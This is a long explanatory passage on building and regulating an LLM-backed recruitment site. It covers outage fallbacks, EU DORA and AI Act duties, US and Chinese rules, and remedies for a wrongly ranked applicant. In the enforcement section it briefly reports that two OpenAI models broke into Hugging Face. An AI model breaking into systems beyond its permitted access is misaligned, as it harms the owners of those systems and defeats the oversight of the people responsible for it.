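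If a fifth of outages hit both providers, both are down 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 of the time. The assistant then works 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.997 of the time and fails for about 2.2 hours a month, still less than half the original 5.1 hours. Two fully independent providers would give much the same result if the switch to the second one failed one time in five, which is quite possible if nobody has tested it.

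Copies in other places help only if someone can switch to them. On 26 December 2024, a power failure at a cloud company's data centre caused error rates above 90% on many of OpenAI's APIs. OpenAI (2024) said it had copies of its databases around the world, but that moving a whole region's work elsewhere required manual help from the cloud company.

The site should therefore ask both providers which cloud companies and regions they use. A gateway makes switching easier, but it can also fail. At 99.9% availability, it would add about 44 minutes of downtime a month.

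### Retries and queues

Retrying is the simplest remedy, and it works well when failures are brief and scattered. If 18% of requests fail at random, all three of three attempts fail only 0.6% of the time. In a real outage, failures aren't random, and retries can make things worse. In the February 2026 incident, OpenAI's own internal services kept retrying, sending more traffic to already overloaded databases.

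The site's software should wait about one second before the first retry, two before the next and then four, with some random variation so that thousands of requests aren't all retried at once. Only one part of the system should handle retries. If the site's server makes four attempts and a gateway makes four for each of those, one question can become 16 requests. After repeated failures, the software should stop calling the provider for a minute or so and use the fallback.

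Retries are riskier when the assistant can act. If the site sends a message to an employer but never receives confirmation, trying again may send it twice. Giving each action a unique number lets the server recognise and ignore a repeat.

A queue suits the ranking feature, which nobody needs within seconds. At 50,000 applications a month, a four-hour outage would leave about 270 waiting, which the site could then process gradually without exceeding its rate limit. The recruiter needs to know that the ranking is incomplete, or she may invite people before the software has assessed everyone. A queue is little use for the assistant, because a candidate who asks a question at noon has probably left by four.

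### Why a fallback model needs its own tests

A fallback model needs a prompt adjusted for it and a run through the 500 test cases, as with any change of model. Otherwise it may choose the wrong function or refuse harmless questions about security jobs just when the site depends on it.

Some faults appear only during the switch. A model that takes over mid-chat has none of the earlier conversation unless the site has stored it. Embeddings from different models aren't compatible, so the site can't use a second provider's embeddings to search an index built with the first's. It needs a second index or a keyword search. Embedding models can fail too. OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024) lists one among the three models most affected by an outage on 25 November 2024.

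A standby account that has never handled traffic may also have a rate limit so low that the provider refuses most requests when all the candidates arrive. Sending 1% of ordinary conversations to the second provider keeps the account active and shows that the key and payment card still work. On Claude Fable 5.2, that would cost about $76 a month with caching. Staff time, a second contract and having another company process candidates' data are larger burdens. The second account would also help if the first provider deliberately cut the site off.

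The second provider will sometimes fail too. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) reported failed API requests and then a separate sign-in problem, and asked signed-in customers not to sign out.

Some sites could buy the same model from a cloud company instead. This needs far less testing, but it wouldn't help if the maker withdrew the model everywhere.

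For the ranking, the site should normally wait instead of switching, so that the same model scores every applicant for a job.

### Doing without the large model

A small open-weight model on the site's own machines can handle simple tasks during an outage, such as sorting messages or summarising one help page. It keeps working when every outside provider is down, but the site pays for machines that may sit idle most of the month. A small model will give more wrong answers, so the site should limit it to questions it has passed the tests on.

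Much of the assistant's work doesn't need a model. If a candidate wants to know whether the hospital has decided, a button can run the same database lookup the model would have requested. A search box can find vacancies, and a page of common questions can explain how long decisions take. This reduced service is cheap and predictable, and I expect most sites would get more from it than from a local model.

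The site should also tell candidates what has happened. During the July 2026 network failure, the University of Colorado's *Service Restored* (2026) listed the affected OpenAI services and suggested that staff and students wait a few minutes before trying again. A notice like that takes little effort and stops people from repeatedly rewording the same question.

Staff can't replace the assistant for everyone. It handles about 137 conversations an hour, which would keep 14 people busy at six minutes each. The site should reserve the human route for candidates who can't wait, such as someone with an interview that afternoon or someone who needs an adjustment for a disability. Candidates need a visible phone number or form that they can find without the assistant, so they can still reach staff when the model fails.

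### When the candidate's connection is the problem

An on-device model, small enough to run on a user's phone or laptop, can work without a connection once it is installed. This helps when the user has no signal, such as on a train, where a second provider would also be unreachable. An on-device model also has no per-token charge and can keep the user's text on the device.

A model with 3 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, which is a lot to download on an expensive mobile connection. A six-turn text chat uses very little data, because the phone exchanges only the new messages and the site's server resends the earlier ones to the provider. Even at a generous 50 kilobytes a chat, the download would use as much data as 30,000 chats. On-device models therefore make most sense where the connection is unreliable, or where the model comes with the phone or people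 can download it over free Wi-Fi. People with the worst connections also often have cheaper phones, which may not have enough memory to run the model.

An on-device model can't show a candidate today's vacancies or whether an employer has made a decision. It could help her draft a covering letter or translate an advert she has already saved, and the app could hold her questions until she is back online.

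### Public rules for critical suppliers

The recruitment site can decide for itself how much downtime to accept. But when many banks depend on one supplier, its failure can affect people who never chose it, and financial regulators have begun to oversee such suppliers directly.

The EU does this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Financial firms must keep registers of their contracts for information technology. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use those registers to find suppliers whose failure would do wide damage, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists the main considerations as systemic relevance, how hard the supplier is to replace, concentration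 and the scope of its services. A supplier then has six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

The first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud, data-centre and network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party only if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The process normally starts with a regulator's recommendation and takes about six months (Linklaters, *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*). The regulators can then set rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate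 it (HM Treasury, 2024).

The UK's critical third parties regime was approaching its first anniversary with no company designated, despite warnings from lawmakers, according to MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year*. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Lewis Silkin expects more to follow (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

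Neither first group of designated suppliers included OpenAI or Anthropic. Both included the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell access to models. A bank is therefore dealing with a designated supplier if it buys an OpenAI model through Microsoft, but not if it buys the same model directly from OpenAI. If it buys directly, DORA still requires the bank to manage the risk itself, including by planning how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function.

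The case for designating model providers as critical is that a single bank can't inspect OpenAI's databases or do much about a weakness in them. It also can't tell whether its fallback provider could handle the load if hundreds of other firms switched to it at once. Vixio's *ESAs’ List Of Critical ICT Providers Marks A Key Milestone* describes DORA as a move from managing risk firm by firm to managing it across the system, which could suit model providers well. A regulator could also check whether a provider had kept the promises it made after an outage.

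One objection to designation is that a chatbot outage doesn't stop payments. If banks use models mainly to summarise documents, an outage is a nuisance. Designation would also add costs that large providers can bear more easily than small ones. Models are easier to replace than a cloud that holds a bank's records, though replacing one still takes time. Several of OpenAI's outages began with maintenance or a power failure at an infrastructure company, so overseeing cloud providers may already address part of the problem. That oversight wouldn't address OpenAI's own decision to make so much depend on two replicas.

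The objections are reasonable while models are used mostly for optional work. They get weaker as banks use models to approve payments or detect fraud, and regulators should be able to see when that happens from DORA's registers. In the meantime, regulators could ask providers to report uptime for each model, using a common definition, and to explain every serious outage publicly. That would cost providers little and help customers outside finance, whom neither regime was designed to protect.

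## Dividing legal duties between provider, developer and deployer

Unlike those financial rules, the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, applies across the economy. A company's duties under it depend on what the software is for and what part the company plays in supplying or using it. The Act covers the recruitment site even if it is run from Leeds, outside the EU, as long as a hospital in Dublin uses its rankings. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law with this year's changes marked, contains these scope rules.

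The Act uses "provider" both for OpenAI, which supplies a model, and for the recruitment site, which builds an AI system and offers it under its own name. Below, "model provider" always means a company like OpenAI.

### From the model to the finished product

The site should first check whether its product contains a general-purpose AI model. GPT-6 Luna clearly is one, since it can write, translate and classify, and developers can build it into many kinds of product. For less obvious cases, the Commission's guidelines use an indicative threshold of 10²³ training operations. Even a model small enough for a phone can count as general-purpose. The guidelines' eight example models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

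OpenAI has the duties of a model provider for Luna, and the site doesn't take on those duties by calling Luna through the API. But the site is the provider of the two systems it built on Luna, the assistant and the ranking.

Schnurr (2026) considers almost the same case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. A company uses an API to send a general-purpose chat system a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. One could also argue that the site built a new system from a bare model and so was its provider from the start. The site's own duties are the same either way, but the help it can demand from OpenAI may differ.

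### Why the ranking is high-risk and the assistant mostly isn't

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruiting and selecting people. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems in May 2026, and its AI Act Service Desk gives the employment examples. Under these guidelines, a tool that scores CVs against a job description is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The site therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by promising that a person always makes the final choice.

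The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that the Act's exceptions for minor tasks don't cover systems that profile people. Profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, so scoring a nurse's CV almost certainly counts. The draft does exempt a tool that only copies information from CVs into a searchable database. The site could use that exception if it only extracted qualifications and dates, but not if a second request then assessed them.

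None of the examples matches the assistant exactly. The draft exempts tools that schedule interviews or acknowledge applications. It also excludes tools that help a candidate improve her CV or find suitable vacancies, because she controls them and only she sees the results. Telling her when the hospital expects to decide seems just as harmless.

A small product change could make the assistant high-risk. If it asked candidates whether they had work permits and forwarded only those who said yes, it would be filtering applicants. Recommending vacancies is harder to classify. The draft treats as high-risk both matching tools used by an employment agency's staff and tools that target job adverts at particular people on social media. A "jobs for you" email from the site falls between these uses and a search that the candidate runs herself.

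For now, the assistant mainly brings transparency duties. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content has had to carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The site can add the notice in an afternoon. Marking is harder because another company's model writes the text. By August, OpenAI had extended its marking systems to audio and planned to add text later, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Act requires marking only as far as technically feasible, so the site should ask its supplier in writing what marking it offers and keep the answer.

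### What the site and the employer must do

As the provider of a high-risk system, the site must manage the ranking's risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, and design it so that a recruiter can understand a score and overrule it. It must also carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. Providers of recruitment tools normally do this themselves, without an outside inspector. The site must then register the system in an EU database and monitor it after launch. The saved test results described earlier would supply some of the evidence, but most of them cover the assistant, so the ranking needs its own tests.

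The employer is the deployer of the ranking. It must follow the site's instructions, tell applicants that it uses the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior recruiter who has to justify every departure from the ranking to a manager arguably lacks that authority. If the employer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the site and the regulator.

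The employer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. The employer has no access to OpenAI's short-lived logs, so the site should keep its own records of each ranking and let the employer export them.

Before first using the ranking, a public hospital must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, including who could be harmed and how they can complain. A private retailer usually doesn't have to do this. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

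The site runs the assistant on its own website, so it is both provider and deployer of the assistant.

### When an employer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a customer can become a provider by rebranding a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, if the hospital offers the ranking under its own name, it takes on the provider's duties, though a contract can allocate them differently.

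A modification is "substantial" if the provider didn't foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking outside applicants to entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose staff for promotion. The retailer feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges candidates from videos. These changes would probably make the retailer the provider of the modified system. If the retailer used the videos to infer emotions, it could also break the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work.

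Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might apply the tool to all its vacancies, or use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off. Either could change who gets an interview without requiring new code.

The site's most common problem will be a new model. In another of Schnurr's variants, a vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version that significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor planned for it in the original assessment. Since OpenAI retires its models, the site will eventually have to replace Luna, so it should specify in its assessment how it will test a replacement and what results it will accept. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A forced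 change of model could end that exemption.

Schnurr also describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which some HR employees use to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If this counts as a new purpose, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system because of what a few employees typed. If it doesn't, an employer could avoid the rules by having a general chatbot rank candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would catch too many deployers. CERRE's project had support or input from Microsoft, which sells such assistants, but the concern is reasonable. I would draw the line at organised use, such as an employer telling its recruiters to compare applicants with the assistant, because the employer has then chosen a purpose for it. I would not count one employee summarising one CV.

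Article 25 doesn't fit every case. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and two others use that score to guide anaesthesia and set alarms after the operation. The maker of the first system recalibrates it, as planned, and its accuracy improves. The same score now indicates a different level of risk, so the other two systems may perform worse even though nobody changed them. No single system has been substantially modified, so the Act's test may miss the problem.

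### What model providers must tell developers

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a model provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and give information to developers that intend to build the model into their systems. An annex to the Act lists the minimum information developers must receive, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the wording of Article 53.

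This would help the site understand Luna's general limits, but it wouldn't show whether Luna gives lower scores to nurses who trained in Manila, because the annex doesn't require tests for particular uses.

Article 25 gives the site a better chance of getting such information. Under the amended text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, when a company turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate, including by providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in the terms may be enough. OpenAI's usage policies allow automated hiring decisions if a person reviews them, which looks more like conditional permission than a refusal.

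Another paragraph of the article requires the site and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, access and help the site needs to comply. The opt-out doesn't cover this paragraph, so it may be the site's stronger argument, especially if Luna counts as a model rather than a system. But the site would pay OpenAI about $20 a month for the ranking, so it would have little power to negotiate.

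### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

A company that fine-tunes a model can become the provider of a new general-purpose model if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by Slaughter and May, explains that this condition comes from the Commission's guidelines. Under the guidelines, using more than a third of the original training compute for fine-tuning is an indication of such a change.

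A common estimate of training compute is 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Suppose the site fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Training on a thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each, three times through, takes

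6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The threshold is about 1.7 million times that amount. To cross it, the site would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, more text than its 50,000 monthly applications would produce in 2,700 years.

If the site can't find out or estimate the original compute, it can use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. The lower threshold is still more than 200,000 times the compute used in the example. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes to the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

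The one-third rule spares ordinary developers paperwork that makes no sense for them. But it is a poor measure of danger, because someone can remove a model's safeguards with very little compute. By calling the criterion indicative, the Commission has left itself some room to act in such a case.

A developer can also become the model provider without doing any training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the provider's duties pass to the developer if the model's maker has explicitly excluded use in the EU and the developer builds the model into a product there anyway. A developer should therefore check for such a clause before choosing a cheap open-weight model.

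### Who owes what, and when

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed those rules but kept 2 August as the start date for enforcement against model providers.

| Duty | Who bears it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, information for developers, copyright policy, training summary | Model provider | Since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026. Models from before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
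| Evaluating and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents | Providers of the most advanced models | As above |
| Telling people they are talking to AI | The site, for the assistant | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on generated content | The site, which needs its supplier's help | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Risk management, conformity assessment, registration | The site, for the ranking | 2 December 2027 |
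| Human oversight, logs, telling applicants | The employer | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Public employers and private firms providing public services | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Mainly the product's maker | 2 August 2028 |

The site shouldn't wait until late 2027 to prepare. Discrimination and data-protection law already apply to the ranking, and if the site doesn't save test results now, it will have little evidence when it has to prove its system is accurate.

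### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The law firm Sorainen reports that procedural rules adopted in July cover the Commission's access to models through their APIs.

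On 24 August 2026 the AI Office formally asked companies that supply general-purpose AI (GPAI) models for information for the first time. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, found them more complicated than the title suggests. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

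The tone had changed by 11 September, when journalists asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what they changed afterwards. A recall would cause an outage at the recruitment site that no provider could fix.

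Several civil society groups want the AI Office to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what model providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, similarly complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Asking questions is a sensible start, but the answers will be of limited use if the AI Office can't verify them.

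National authorities supervise the recruitment site, while the AI Office supervises systems such as ChatGPT that come from the same company as the model. Many member states have been slow to prepare. According to 高, only eight had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

The site can also complain to the European Commission about its model provider, following the procedure in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The site fills in a form in any official EU language, explains why it counts as a downstream provider, and gives reasons and enough information to assess the alleged breach. It could have grounds for a complaint if OpenAI refused to tell it what Luna's limits were. A price rise or a closed account wouldn't be grounds unless it also involved a breach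 of the rules for models.

No complaint through this channel is publicly known, but the Commission handles complaints confidentially, so some may have been filed. Developers may hesitate to use it because they must give the Commission their names, and the details of a complaint could identify them to a company that can suspend their access. The channel also guarantees no deadline and offers no compensation. I expect it to work better for trade associations that can collect evidence from many developers, if they can show that they or their members qualify.

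### The United States and China

The United States has no single law like the AI Act, and its rules on hiring tools fall mainly on employers. Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit calculates impact ratios, which compare how often different groups score well. If 44% of women and 54% of men score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.44/0.54, or 0.81. The employer must publish these ratios, but the law sets no minimum. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, so the compliance rate is unknown.

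Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions and has prohibited uses that discriminate. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that divided duties between developers and deployers of high-risk systems, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It places no duties on a recruitment site that only calls such a model.

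A federal budget bill would have imposed a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove that provision. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the site and its customers should follow these laws unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord could improve the models that the site buys, but it does not give the site a right to see an audit or place any duties on employers.

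China regulates API-based products more directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public, including through an API, and hold them responsible for the content. Companies must file with the government if their service could influence public opinion. An application that calls an already filed model can use a simpler local registration, but must display the model's name and filing number. The rules are partly meant to control speech, which other countries should not copy, but the display requirement would be useful elsewhere. For example, parents who bought a talking toy could check which company's model it uses.

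### Should the duties sit upstream or downstream?

The case for putting duties on model providers is that they know how they trained the model and can fix a fault once for every customer. If Luna gives lower scores to CVs with Nigerian names, OpenAI can test for this with far less effort than thousands of developers working separately, most of whom would never test for it. A developer who did find the bias might be unable to explain it without seeing the model's full reasoning.

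But OpenAI doesn't know whether a job requires fluent Polish or whether the recruiter reads past the top 30. It also can't judge the effect of every line in a developer's system prompt, and Neumann and colleagues found that one line about the person asking can change a ranking. To take responsibility for all this, OpenAI would have to monitor its customers much more closely and give up zero retention, or ban hiring uses. It would probably choose the ban for a customer that spends $20 a month.

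Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told 高 that the companies supplying the technology, the organisations applying it and governments all share responsibility. That is true, but a site with ten employees needs to know which duties are its own. It is more useful to give each duty to whoever can find and fix the problem most cheaply, and to require the others to provide the information needed. The Act mostly does this. OpenAI documents the model, the site tests the ranking, and the employer makes sure that someone competent can overrule it.

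The Act is weakest on information sharing, because a small developer has to prove that its system is accurate while depending on a supplier that may have opted out of helping. The AI Office can publish voluntary template terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and some of their suppliers. It should write a version for model APIs that gives developers the results of bias tests on common high-risk uses, enough notice of model changes to repeat their own tests, and a named contact for failures they can't explain.

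## Tracing responsibility and obtaining redress after harm

Suppose a nurse who trained in Manila and has nine years' experience in intensive care applies to a hospital in Dublin through the recruitment site. The hospital rejects her but interviews her friend, who trained in Cork and has less experience. The nurse suspects the ranking feature. She may be right, but several faults could have put her low on the list, and she has no evidence to distinguish between them.

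### Finding the cause

| Possible cause | Evidence that would reveal it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna gives nurses trained abroad lower scores | The exact model version and settings, and repeated runs of her CV with only the place of training changed | The site can run this test while the version is available. OpenAI has the model and any bias tests of its own |
| A line in the system prompt, perhaps one the hospital asked for, favours local candidates | The full prompt in use that day | The site |
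| The site sent Luna the wrong material, such as an old job description | The documents and any tool results that went with her CV | The site |
| A filter deleted something important | Her CV before and after filtering | The site |
| The hospital never looked below 30th place | Records of who opened her application, when, and why they rejected it | The hospital, and perhaps the site's access logs |

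An investigator should start with the hospital's records. If a recruiter read all 300 applications without opening the ranking, the other possible causes don't matter. If nobody opened the nurse's application, her score probably decided the outcome.

The site can then replay her application. Suppose the hospital invited everyone who scored at least 70, and she got 62. Because scores vary between runs, the site averages 20 runs of each version. When it changes her training and nursing licence from Philippine to Irish ones, her score rises to 73, which looks like bias in the model. But her real CV scores 72 when the site switches off the filter that removes personal details. The filter had deleted "Philippines" from the name of her licensing body, and Luna had treated her as unlicensed. With only the first test, the site would have blamed OpenAI for an error caused by its own filter.

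Some failures have more than one cause. Suppose she would have passed if the site had removed either the filter or a line the hospital had added to the prompt. The site would then be right to blame the line, and the hospital would be right to blame the filter.

Evidence can also disappear before anyone asks for it. OpenAI normally deletes its abuse logs within 30 days, and the EU AI Act will require the hospital to keep its logs for only six months. In Ireland, a job applicant normally has six months to bring a discrimination complaint, extendable to twelve. A hospital that keeps logs only for the minimum period could delete them in the same week an applicant files. If OpenAI has retired the model by then, the site can't rerun her application on it either.

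The site should keep a record of each ranking for at least a year, including the model version, the full prompt, the text before and after filtering, the model's reply and what the recruiter did next. It should delete the record once the time for claims has passed, because an archive of CVs is a privacy risk.

### The accountability horizon

The nurse deals only with the site's public pages and the hospital. The hospital has a contract with the site's operator but may not know which model the site uses. The operator knows that the site uses Luna, but not who labelled the training data. OpenAI knows the operator's account but may never have heard of the hospital.

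Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call the limit of each party's view its "accountability horizon". A company can usually see the businesses it deals with directly, and sometimes their suppliers, but little beyond that. According to Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, this is a problem for regulators because most proposed rules assume that somebody controls the whole system, when often no single organisation can fairly be held responsible for the result.

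The horizon also makes it hard to prepare for complaints, because a company that doesn't know who its technology will affect can't easily decide which records those people will need. Neumann and colleagues apply the idea to layered system prompts, which are often not fully visible to any single organisation.

Part of this problem would be easy to fix. The site could tell the hospital in one sentence which model it uses, and its contract could require it to pass on OpenAI's notices about known faults. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies withhold what they know about risks mostly for commercial reasons. But it adds that a company may not know it has created a risk, in which case a duty to share information would not help.

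### How explanations lose accuracy

If a hospital explains why it rejected a nurse's job application, she might use the explanation to improve her next one. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to such explanations when several companies each supply part of a hiring tool.

One common type of explanation estimates how much an applicant's score would change if each fact about the applicant changed slightly. A company with access to the whole tool can make small changes and watch the score. In a supply chain, each company can do this only for its own part, and has to combine its estimates with those from its suppliers. Suppose one company's CV reader adds 2 points of "seniority" for each year of experience, and another company's model adds 3 points to the final score for each point of seniority. Each year of experience then adds 6 points to the final score.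 If each company's estimate is 20% too high, the combined estimate is 2.4 × 3.6 = 8.64 points, which is 44% too high.

Hopkins and colleagues proved a limit on how large the error can get. For a straight chain of *d* models, the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

*C*^(*d* − 1) × *E* + *K*(1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d* − 2)),

where *E* is the error in the explanation from the start of the chain, and *C* and *K* depend on the models and on how accurately each company explains its own part. If *C* is 2 and both *E* and *K* are 1, the limit is 3 for two models, 7 for three and 15 for four. It grows exponentially only if *C* is greater than 1. Real chains can do better than the limit, though Hopkins and colleagues show that it can't be tightened in general.

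They also simulated chains of small neural networks, using 12 numbers to represent each applicant. In each of 50 trials, they compared the combined explanations for 100 inputs with explanations made with access to the whole system. The two kinds of explanation disagreed more when the chain was longer and when each model had more suppliers. People who followed the combined explanation also had to change more to turn a rejection into an acceptance, so the nurse might, for example, pay for a course she didn't need.

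The study used tiny networks and artificial data, so its results don't show how large the problem is in real hiring. It also didn't test written explanations like those Luna would give. Hopkins and colleagues assumed that a company at the end of a chain would rarely query its suppliers' models directly, because one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries. That assumption is reasonable when every applicant needs an explanation, but less so for a single dispute. At the site's prices, rerunning the nurse's application 1,000 times would cost about 40 cents on Luna and $32 on Claude Fable 5.2. The site should therefore test the complete system whenever an applicant challenges a rejection.

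### What each party can offer the nurse

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish four responses to harm from an AI supply chain. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. In the nurse's case, they could look like this:

| | Hospital | Recruitment site | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
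| Recourse | Stop using the ranking for this vacancy | Switch off the faulty filter | Withdraw a faulty model version |
| Repair | Read her application and interview her if she qualifies | Rank all the applicants again | Correct the model |
| Reparation | Compensate her | Compensate her or refund the hospital | Compensate her or refund the site |
| Prevention | Regularly read a sample of low-ranked applications | Add her case to the test set | Test new versions for the same fault and warn developers |

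She probably wants an interview more than anything else, and only the hospital can give her one. That may be impossible once it has filled the post, so speed matters more to her than a perfect account of the cause.

According to the study, a remedy has to be achievable, and the necessary parties have to agree to it or be forced to accept it. In its main example, a company updates the software that transcribes doctors' notes, and the new version mistranscribes some medical terms when doctors have certain accents. Another company's model, which uses those notes to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, starts to miss cases. Hospitals blame the sepsis model and cancel their contracts. But if they switch to a competitor that uses the same transcription software, they may have the same problem. Similarly, the Dublin hospital could leave the recruitment site for another one that also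 runs on Luna.

Hopkins and colleagues expect the balance of power to affect who gets a remedy. A supplier that controls the whole chain can find a fault more easily but has little reason to admit it. Independent suppliers may offer refunds to keep their customers, but may not know enough about each other to find the fault. This reasoning is plausible, but the example is hypothetical and the researchers did no interviews, so the study can't show how often injured people get any of the four responses.

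### How contracts move the loss

Suppose the nurse wins her discrimination case and the hospital has to pay her €13,000, normally the most Irish law allows for someone who wasn't an employee. The hospital recovers the money from the site under their contract. The site then looks for a way to recover it from its model provider.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None beyond what the terms expressly state |
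| Usual limit on what the provider pays | The customer's payments over the previous 12 months | The same |
| Claims the provider covers for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims over paid use |
| Claims the customer covers for the provider | Claims related to its application or content, or to use that breaks the agreement | Claims related to its inputs, or to use that breaks certain rules |

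The Anthropic column comes from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The OpenAI column comes mainly from OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates that agreement's successor to 1 January 2026. The 12-month limit also appears in the agreement for US government buyers, approved in April 2026.

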